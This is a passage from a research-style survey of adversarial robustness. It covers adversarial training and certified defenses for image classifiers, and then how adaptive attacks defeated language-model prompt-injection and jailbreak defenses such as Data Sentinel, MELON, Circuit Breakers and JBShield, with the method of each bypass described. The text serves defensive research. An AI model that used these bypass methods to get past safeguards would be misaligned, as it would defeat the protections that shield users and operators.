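Carlini says that he alone has broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He is also an author of three of the five studies in the table. The number of defenses known to be broken therefore depends at least as much on how much time a few people have spent looking as on how many weak defenses exist. The two studies from 2022 didn't involve him and had much the same results, so the pattern isn't due only to his work.

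Researchers keep reusing the ideas behind broken defenses, though it is harder to say how often they keep citing the defenses themselves. Three of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues picked were ensembles, although He and colleagues had argued in 2017 that combining weak defenses doesn't produce a strong one. Another, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, much like earlier defenses that adaptive attacks had already broken. Carlini was most worried that the new papers explained at length why their defenses didn't merely obstruct the attacker's search, a well-known failure by then, even though the defenses did exactly that.

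The lesson took even longer to reach other fields. In 2022, five years after the attacks on the ten detectors, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that designers of graph defenses still tested almost exclusively with attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. One exception was SVD-GCN, a defense that simplifies the graph before classifying it. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack and found some weakness, but a better adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 9%.

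## The image defenses that held up: adversarial training and certified bounds

Adversarial training and certified defenses are the two families of image defense that have survived close attention from expert attackers. An adversarially trained network's score comes from testing it against attacks, so it is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy. A certified score comes from a proof, so no attack within the stated limit can push the model's accuracy below it.

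### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to every image. If θ stands for the weights, the goal is:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*dᵢ*| ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; θ), *y*) ]

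The designer solves the outer minimization against an attacker who solves the inner maximization. If the designer could get the resulting value close to zero, hardly any allowed change would fool the network, whichever attack found it.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

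1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network with its current weights to find a damaging change to each image. (They used seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10.)
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Discard the altered images and move on to the next batch.

Step 3 might not make progress, because changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, guarantees progress if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

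The network also has to be large, because the boundary between classes must go around a small region surrounding each image instead of a single point. When Mądry and colleagues tried to train small networks against PGD, some of the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, even though they could learn to classify images that hadn't been attacked.

### Why the attacks have to be fresh

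Changing a network's weights shifts its weak points, so an attack computed earlier may stop working. Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when it is computed against a different network. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD against the network itself cut this to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed against a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed against an ordinarily trained version.

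A network can therefore resist a large collection of stored attacks and still be easy to fool with a new one. Another team had trained on attacks generated against other networks in order to resist black-box attackers. Mądry and colleagues point out that white-box PGD still reliably found adversarial examples.

Training on newly computed adversarial examples doesn't help much if the attack is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, the network learned to recognize the narrow range of patterns that FGSM produces. It did badly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues got a good result from FGSM training in 2014, but they measured it with FGSM itself, so they couldn't have detected this problem. With a small ε, one step is often nearly as good as many, because the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance.

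### What robustness costs

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% accuracy on unattacked images with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered that by about eight percentage points, which is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a smaller ε of 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points.

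About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 figure only slightly, to 7.9 points, but lowers the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% right. The robust model thus makes about 13 times as many mistakes on these images, though some of that gap comes from differences in design.

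Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. A common version, which runs ten steps of PGD on every batch, takes about nine times as much per training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The paper's best model, which sorts thumbnail images into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. By the paper's method of estimation, that is about one-fortieth of the computation used to train Llama-7B, a language model.

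### Robust accuracy since 2017

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255 is about 75%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set the leaderboard record of 75.28% in *MeanSparse* (2024) by modifying the model that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). All the robust accuracies in this table were measured with AutoAttack.

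| Year | Approach | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The original PGD training | 87% | 44.0% |
| 2023 | Larger network, 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Still larger network, more generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same network, modified after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, much longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

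The record deserves some caution. After training, Amini and colleagues insert an operation throughout the network that replaces any internal value close to its usual average with that average. They argue that these small variations carry little information but give an attacker something to exploit. They wait until after training because the operation has zero slope in the range where most values lie, which would block the training signal. It can block a gradient attack in the same way, as with the shattered gradients described earlier. The 1.6-point gain is therefore less certain than the unmodified model's 73.7%. The vision transformer reaches about 75% without such an operation.

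Much of the improvement since 2017 has come from training on images generated by another model. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and adversarial training tends to overfit them, so robustness on new images gets worse while the training loss is still falling. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of generated images on a single network design by varying the mix of real and generated images. The network's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.9% when trained on real images alone, 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.6% with generated images alone.

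Progress has slowed despite all this extra data. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said the best CIFAR-10 results rose roughly in a straight line until 2020 and then plateaued. If the earlier trend had continued, he said, they would have reached something like 90% by 2024. "Plateau" is a little harsh, since the record rose by four points between 2023 and 2024, but it was still about 15 points short of that trend.

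The leaderboard record hasn't changed since. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entries were from 2024. This may be partly because researchers have stopped submitting models. The 2025 vision transformer is evidently missing, since its ordinary accuracy is higher than that of any CIFAR-10 model Bunzel lists for this ε. But recent gains in the method itself are small. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to imitate the internal representations of an image generator, and raised robust accuracy on a medium-sized network from 71.3% to 72.0%.

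Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far additional computing power could improve adversarial training. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack. Even reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

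Flaws in the test may partly explain the ceiling. Three members of the team, together with GPT-4, tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. By the team's criteria, 727 of these images no longer fitted their original labels, either because they had become unrecognizable or because they now looked like something else. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would have correctly classified all the attacked images they weren't shown, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from the same team are too few to settle the exact figure. Still, an attack on a robust network at 8/255 can apparently change what a small image shows, and a model's score shouldn't be lowered for responding to that change.

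All of these scores apply to one kind of change. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, noted that PGD training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. Huang and colleagues list a large network trained against per-pixel changes that keeps 70.7% accuracy under its own limit and 69.8% when the attacker may instead move the image a straight-line distance of 0.5. Wu and colleagues list a network of the same design, from the leaderboard for straight-line changes, that keeps 85.0% at that distance. The first network's protection carries over to straight-line changes, but its accuracy there is about 15 points lower than the second's.

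### Randomized smoothing

Exact certification methods check every possible change, but by 2019 they had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Faster methods use conservative approximations, so they sometimes fail to certify a safe image. None of them could handle networks large enough for ImageNet.

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by making many copies, adding different random noise to each, running an ordinary classifier on all of them and returning the most common answer. Its guarantees come from these votes and require no analysis of the network. Earlier work had already obtained guarantees this way, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee possible from the votes alone.

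Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and that the classifier gives the winning label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within a straight-line distance of:

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 0.99, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

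*R* = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The proof rests on the fact that moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes have to stay the same. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary, directly in the attacker's path. If the attacker moves the image a distance *r*, the winning label still keeps at least this share of the votes:

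Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the original label with at least 91% of the votes, and a move of 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the label could flip. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the attacker's method, so the guarantee holds even if attackers find a better search method.

A distance of 1.16 is enough to change a single pixel value from 0 to 255, which the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255 forbids. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so this certificate doesn't rule out every attack allowed by that limit. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers changes of up to about 5/255.

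No one knows *p* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower estimate, chosen so that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying *p* = 0.99 this way requires about 99,100 of the votes to agree. Even when the vote is unanimous, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, because *p* = 1 can't be proved from a finite sample. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

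Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. These are the results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. Even the 49% figure applies only to a very small change. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, moves each color value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

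Certified methods have improved since 2019, but Huang and colleagues still report in 2026 that they often make the model much slower to run, or do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained networks. A model can also be robust but get a low certified score because the proof is weak. RobustBench's founders, Croce and colleagues, left certified scores off their leaderboard because such scores often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind.

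### What "certified" leaves open

A certified bound guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same near a particular image, but that label may be wrong. Published tests account for this by counting only images that are both correctly classified and certified, since the researchers know the correct labels. The user of a deployed classifier has an image of unknown origin and no correct label to compare with, so they can't tell from the certificate whether the label is right.

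An attacker can exploit this by moving an image well beyond its certified radius, to a point where the model confidently assigns the wrong label. Suppose the model labels an image "cat" with a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker wants it labeled "dog" with the same radius. The two certified regions can't overlap, because the model gives each image only one label, so the attacker has to move the image by at least 2.32. If the model gives nearly all its votes to "dog" there, the user receives a wrong label with a strong, valid certificate.

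*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that changes images by a large straight-line distance in ways that are hard to notice. The resulting images get both a wrong label and a high-confidence certificate. Despite its title, the paper acknowledges that the original certificates remain valid. The attack doesn't break the defense by the definition used here, because it goes outside the threat model. It does show that a certificate is not reliable evidence that an image is genuine or that its label is correct.

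Certificates can also help an attacker. If the published radius is 1.16, an attacker knows there is no point in searching any closer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to guide the search for the smallest change that fools a model. Its method found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. These adversarial examples still lie outside the certified radius, so they don't invalidate the proof.

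Certificates hold only with a stated confidence, so if each has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, 10,000 of them could include up to ten false ones on average. The theorem also describes the result of an unlimited vote, but a real classifier takes a limited one and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to even and make the classifier abstain on many images. This doesn't produce a wrong label, but it is still a failure if the system needs an answer.

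### Why these claims survived

Neither defense relies on hiding anything from the attacker. An adversarially trained network normally has gradients that an attacker can use. Mądry and colleagues also released their code and invited others to attack it. Smoothing uses random noise, but its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the noise level and every weight.

Both teams also made modest claims and stated exactly which changes those claims covered. Mądry and colleagues called their own CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory", and Cohen and colleagues certified fewer than half of the ImageNet pictures even at the smallest radius in their table. Such claims are easier to defend than a claim of near-perfect robustness. But low scores alone are no achievement, as cascade adversarial training showed. Adversarial training and smoothing are valuable because they still score far better than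 an undefended network.

Certified bounds justify more confidence than adversarial training does. A stronger attack could still lower the 75% for adversarial training, although years of attempts have usually lowered such figures by only a few points. A smoothing certificate can be wrong only if the proof or code contains an error or, with small probability, if the random sample is misleading. Designers who want that assurance generally have to accept slower classification or protection against smaller changes.

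## How language-model defenses fared under adaptive attack

Adversarial training held up on images because its designers recomputed the attacks throughout training. Designers of language-model defenses have mostly trained and tested against fixed collections of known attacks instead. To find out how misleading those tests are, Nasr and colleagues picked 12 defenses of four kinds:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to what the model reads (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO).
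- Training defenses fine-tune the model on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign).
- Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor).
- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate (Data Sentinel, MELON).

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection.

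### The attacks and their results

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing text, scoring how well it worked, and using the best attempts to propose better ones. The proposals came from four sources. The first, a gradient-based token search called GCG, was used only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed the text and the team updated the model's weights according to the scores. In the search attack, a language model with fixed weights rewrote promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries. The fourth source was a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

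Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant with tools such as email and reads some material containing planted instructions. The table compares earlier tests with the new automated attacks.

| Defense | Kind | Earlier tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
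| Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | near 0% | 100% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, then 95% |

The earlier figures for Meta SecAlign, Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers come from their designers. The Circuit Breakers figure is an average over single-turn attacks, quoted in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). The other earlier figures come from Nasr and colleagues' runs of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, with Llama 3.3 70B as the base model for MELON and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rest. The new attacks also succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and in every test against StruQ.

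Some of these defenses hardly worked even against fixed attacks. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on Gemini only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues mention rates as low as 1% for the prompting defenses, but in their detailed results, rates that low appear only on models that resisted the fixed attack without extra prompting.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The search succeeded on 75% of scenarios with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits their other models but not this one. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

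Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, also made the attacker's job slightly harder. The search always succeeded against the original Llama model, typically after 14 queries, while a successful search against Meta SecAlign typically took 37. This improvement is far smaller than a 2% success rate suggests.

### Why each kind failed

Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are designed for attacks that distract the model from its task. But many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step the task required, so reminding the model of the task didn't help. RPO uses a protective prompt optimized against known attacks, but that prompt didn't work against new ones.

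The three training defenses failed for much the same reason as image networks trained on stored attacks. The defenses' designers generated example attacks using fixed rules and optimization, and the models learned to resist those examples. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly got past the defenses by imitating messages from the system's operator.

Filters have a harder problem because a planted instruction can look like an ordinary office note. A filter that sees only the note can't tell whether the user would want the assistant to act on it. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also blocked legitimate work, cutting the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left that figure almost unchanged at 72%, but stopped very few attacks.

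Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the second model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The attacker found text that let the second model repeat the word but still changed the main task by redefining its terms. The target model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

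MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize. If both runs take the same action, MELON flags the action as caused by planted text. The search beat this check 76% of the time without any information about MELON, so that attack wasn't adaptive by the definition used here. When the attacker model was given MELON's design, it wrote text that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and success rose to 95%.

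### People against the automated search

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that automated tests can't yet replace people.

However, this compares one run of the search with hundreds of people. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of solving a scenario, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would solve it. The search might also have done better if it had been restarted several times, since its results varied a lot between runs.

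Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. Three people are too few to show whether a skilled individual beats the search. But the search missed weaknesses that other attackers could find, so a defense that survives it may still be easy to break.

The success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9% of contestants' submissions worked without PromptGuard and 24% worked with it. The contest rewarded the shortest working text, so contestants kept submitting trimmed versions of attacks that had already succeeded. The higher rate therefore probably doesn't mean that PromptGuard helped them.

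### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defenses for variety, so their results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't add a new action. The team skipped these because the attack would certainly fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such defenses suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a way to test CaMeL and similar systems, and describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

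Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, but successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries. Lack of feedback is a more serious practical limit than the attack budget. The search used the assistant's output after every attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's email may never see the result. Such an attacker would need a similar system to practice on, which is easy to arrange for a public product and harder for a private one.

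Other work supports the general finding. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses they examined. Zloczower and three co-authors (2026) surveyed 15 defenses meant to stop people from removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. These defenses hid the path to the harmful behavior without removing the behavior, a shared weakness much like obfuscated gradients. The team then built a single adaptive attack that exploited it.

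### The designers of Meta SecAlign reply

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped design StruQ, acknowledge in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) that adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against StruQ's successor, Meta SecAlign. Their co-author Chawin Sitawarin built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues' paper.

Other tests had already shown that how robust a defense appears depends heavily on the attack used. In *PISmith* (2026), an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign 87% of the time on its first try, and every time within ten. TAP, a standard jailbreak baseline, succeeded 11% of the time on its first try. But when Chen and colleagues gave TAP up to 800 tries on a different benchmark, it reached 85% against a model of the same size trained with the same recipe.

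Chen and colleagues blame two choices in the original training. One was to train on weak, fixed attacks. The other was the loss function, called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each example, the model learns to prefer a safe reply, which ignores the planted instruction, over an unsafe one, which obeys it. Its preference is the odds of the safe reply, meaning the probability of the safe reply divided by that of the unsafe one. DPO compares the new model's odds with those of the original, undefended model:

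*m* = β · log(new odds / original odds), and loss = log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ)

An example's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*ᵐ), so it weakens as *m* grows. DPO measures both models' odds on the text that contains the attack, which easily succeeds against the original model. Training therefore rewards the new model for a slight improvement over a very poor baseline. The new loss, SecPO, measures the original model's odds on the same text with the attack removed.

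Suppose the original model prefers the unsafe reply by 100 to 1 under attack and the safe reply by 100 to 1 without it. Suppose also that the new model is undecided between them and that β is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use. With DPO, *m* is 0.1 × log(100), or 0.46, and the pressure is 0.39. With SecPO, *m* is −0.46 and the pressure is 0.61, about 1.6 times as strong. The extra pressure applies to the examples where the attack changed the original model's behavior most.

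Chen and colleagues also applied adversarial training to prompt injection. For each training example, a version of PAIR tried 240 attacks on the current model, which then trained on the best one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They reused the attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

On AgentDojo, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 65 of 80 scenarios against the undefended Qwen model, in 63 after Meta SecAlign's training and in 7 after the new training. The new model did as well on ordinary tasks as the undefended one. The success rates of two other attacks that weren't used in training fell from 90% to 12.5% and from 94% to 1.8%.

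This is a surprisingly good result for stored attacks, which had worked badly for image networks. Attacks written in ordinary language may carry over between models better than pixel changes do. But the designers ran these tests themselves, and their threat model excludes attackers who use gradients. They argue that real attackers rarely have a model's weights, and that filters can catch the garbled text gradient attacks produce. However, they have published the new model's weights, so anyone can try a gradient attack on it, such as the token search from *Claudini* that broke Meta SecAlign.

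A second new defense has similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes training models on a variety of successful attacks. After this training, the most effective of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5% on another.

Training can also miss a type of attack. The released Meta SecAlign stopped every immediate injection in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), but 11.8% of delayed ones succeeded. A delayed injection takes effect only after a later message from the user, when the planted text is already part of the conversation history and the model no longer treats it as untrusted.

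### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when that activity starts to lead toward harmful output. Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate against it, and two other re-evaluations found weaknesses. In one, Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% by feeding altered numbers directly into the model in place of words. Their attack requires access to the model's weights, but the defense's designers had tested an attack of this kind themselves, and Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to it.

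*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* used gradually escalating conversations, and 54.2% of its attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence against the 3.8% success rate that the defense's designers reported, which covered only single messages. The test also had just ten goals, and the automated scorer's judgments of success sometimes differed from the researchers' own. The researchers repeated five attacks by hand to confirm that those worked.

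JBShield checks for two signals inside a model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers reported that an adapted GCG attack never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but they didn't describe the attack in detail or release its code. Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own attack in *Revisiting JBShield*. Because JBShield requires both signals, an attacker has to suppress only one to evade it.

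Derya and Sunar first tried to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, but JBShield's detector caught nearly everything. They then added a term to reduce the harmful-content signal. Success rates averaged 46.2% across five settings, with a high of 53.4%, and reached 64.1% when they recalibrated the detector and attacked it again. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal activity when it detects a signal, which lowered the 53.4% result to 30.7%.

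These percentages count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate attack. The combined method produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of them succeeded (53.4%). A simpler version, which only suppressed the harmful-content signal, produced 94 candidates, and 47 of them also succeeded (50%). The combined method's rate is higher only because it produced fewer candidates. Both attacks succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so JBShield is clearly broken by either one.

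Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement checks three layers of the model instead of one and flags prompts that produce unusual internal patterns. Their adaptive attack succeeded against it only 7% of the time, with 13 times as many search steps. But the new detector caught only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. An attacker might therefore do better with PAIR than with the adaptive attack, so 7% is a poor estimate of the worst-case success rate. All these tests used a single model.

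### Combining defenses

If each defense fails on different attacks, a combination might stop most of them. Luo and Han tested this for jailbreaks with 15 defenses. Their most secure combination had two input filters, a reminder added to the prompt and three output filters. It cut attack success by 97.4% on average, but it also lowered answer quality by 9% and added about two seconds of delay. On two newer models, it cut attack success by at least 96% but also rejected about 8% of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding topics.

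Luo and Han used fixed attack methods, chosen from groups of similar attacks by how well each worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing from the same nine attacks on Gemma 3, a small open model. The attacks that looked most dangerous before a defense was added had an average risk score of 0.57 afterward, compared with 0.87 when the attacks were chosen with the defense in mind. Luo and Han's 97.4% therefore applies only to attackers who don't adjust to the combination.

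Nasr and colleagues ran their search against some combinations of defenses and found small gains. PIGuard on the ordinary Llama model let through 61% of attacks. Replacing that model with Meta SecAlign raised the figure to 64%, so the extra training gave no measurable benefit. Model Armor let through 82% with either model. With MELON, the replacement reduced attack success from 95% to 84%. Each combination had only two defenses, and none of these studies ran a strong adaptive attack on a combination as large as Luo and Han's.

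### What automated judges get wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated jailbreak judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The first has 400 answers, including refusals. The second has 330 answers and is harder because its makers removed refusals.

| Judge | Agreement with people, first set | Agreement with people, second set |
|---|---|---|
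| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongReject | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench | 88.3% | below 93% |
| JailbreakBench | lowest overall score | 85.5% |

JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best on both sets. The JADES team made the first set but not the second, so an advantage on its own data can't explain the whole result. JailbreakBench's low scores may partly result from how the test was run, because Mu ran five of the judges on one shared language model instead of the models their makers recommend.

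An agreement of 85.5% sounds better than it is. People counted 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge recognized 55 of those and wrongly added 30 others, so over a third of its "successes" were failures. The overall rate still looks nearly right (26% against a true 22%) because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They won't cancel in general. If *t* is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes the judge recognizes and *f* the share of failures it counts as successes, then:

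measured rate = *t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Here *h* is about 75% and *f* about 12%. With the same error rates, a true success rate of 90% would show up as 69%, making the attack look weaker than it is. A true rate of zero would show up as 12%, making a perfect defense look leaky. (The second error would be smaller for a defense that simply refuses, since refusals are easier to recognize.)

Repeated attempts make false positives a much bigger problem. Even JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures in the second set as successes. At that rate, if an attacker gets 50 failed answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 86% chance that the judge counts at least one as a success. An automated search is also guided by the judge's score, so it tends to find the answers that the judge gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where their attacker learned to raise its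 score by repeating a phrase many times.

Simple word checks have similar problems. One prompt-injection benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the answer, so when that word is "cat", an answer containing "indicate" can count. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs and found 67 false successes. They then counted a success only if nine verdicts from three language models all agreed, which matched their own reading every time.

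These errors are less likely to affect the main results of Nasr and colleagues. For eight of the 12 defenses, including Meta SecAlign, the AgentDojo benchmark checks whether the assistant carried out the planted action, such as sending a particular email. The team also checked every attack by hand to make sure none was wrongly scored as a success.

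## Why attackers have the advantage, and where the argument is weak

In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote that it was so far much easier to fool a model than to build one that can't be fooled, but they left open whether this would always be true. The usual argument that it will has four premises: the defender must cover every input, the attacker moves last, the attacker can keep trying, and researchers gain little from breaking their own defenses. All four are partly true, but incentives can change, so only the first three could make the advantage permanent.

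### One success against every allowed input

An attack paper has to show that some inputs defeat a particular model, while a defense paper makes a claim about every input the threat model allows. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, calls attack claims existential and defense claims universal.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and with ε at 8/255 an attacker can set each of them to as many as 17 levels (eight steps up, eight steps down, or no change). One picture therefore has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions. The attacker needs only one that the model gets wrong, while the defender has to be right about all of them. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compare testing a defense to proving that something is impossible, where mistakes are easy to make and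 take an expert to find.

This premise is about a single picture, but most defense claims cover many. A designer who reports 60% robust accuracy has already conceded that the model gets 40% of pictures wrong under attack, so one more misclassified picture doesn't refute the claim. To break that defense, an attacker has to succeed on a large share of the pictures the designer claimed to protect. The premise is a bigger problem for defenses against jailbreaks, where a single harmful answer may be enough to do damage.

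Some attackers also need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works on every one of *k* tries. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of working all five times. One success is enough for someone who wants a single forbidden answer, but someone running an automated fraud on a jailbroken model needs the attack to work every time.

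Some universal claims can be proved, as randomized smoothing does for every change within a given radius. Goodfellow and Papernot attributed the difficulty of defense to a lack of good theoretical tools for describing the solutions to the attacker's search problem in a neural network, a gap in knowledge that might close.

### The attacker moves last

By Kerckhoffs' principle, attackers in research get to study the finished defense. A toy game shows how much this can be worth. Defense 1 stops attack A but not attack B, and defense 2 stops B but not A. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker always wins. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender always wins. In general, if *H*(*D*, *A*) is the harm that attack *A* does against defense *D*, then:

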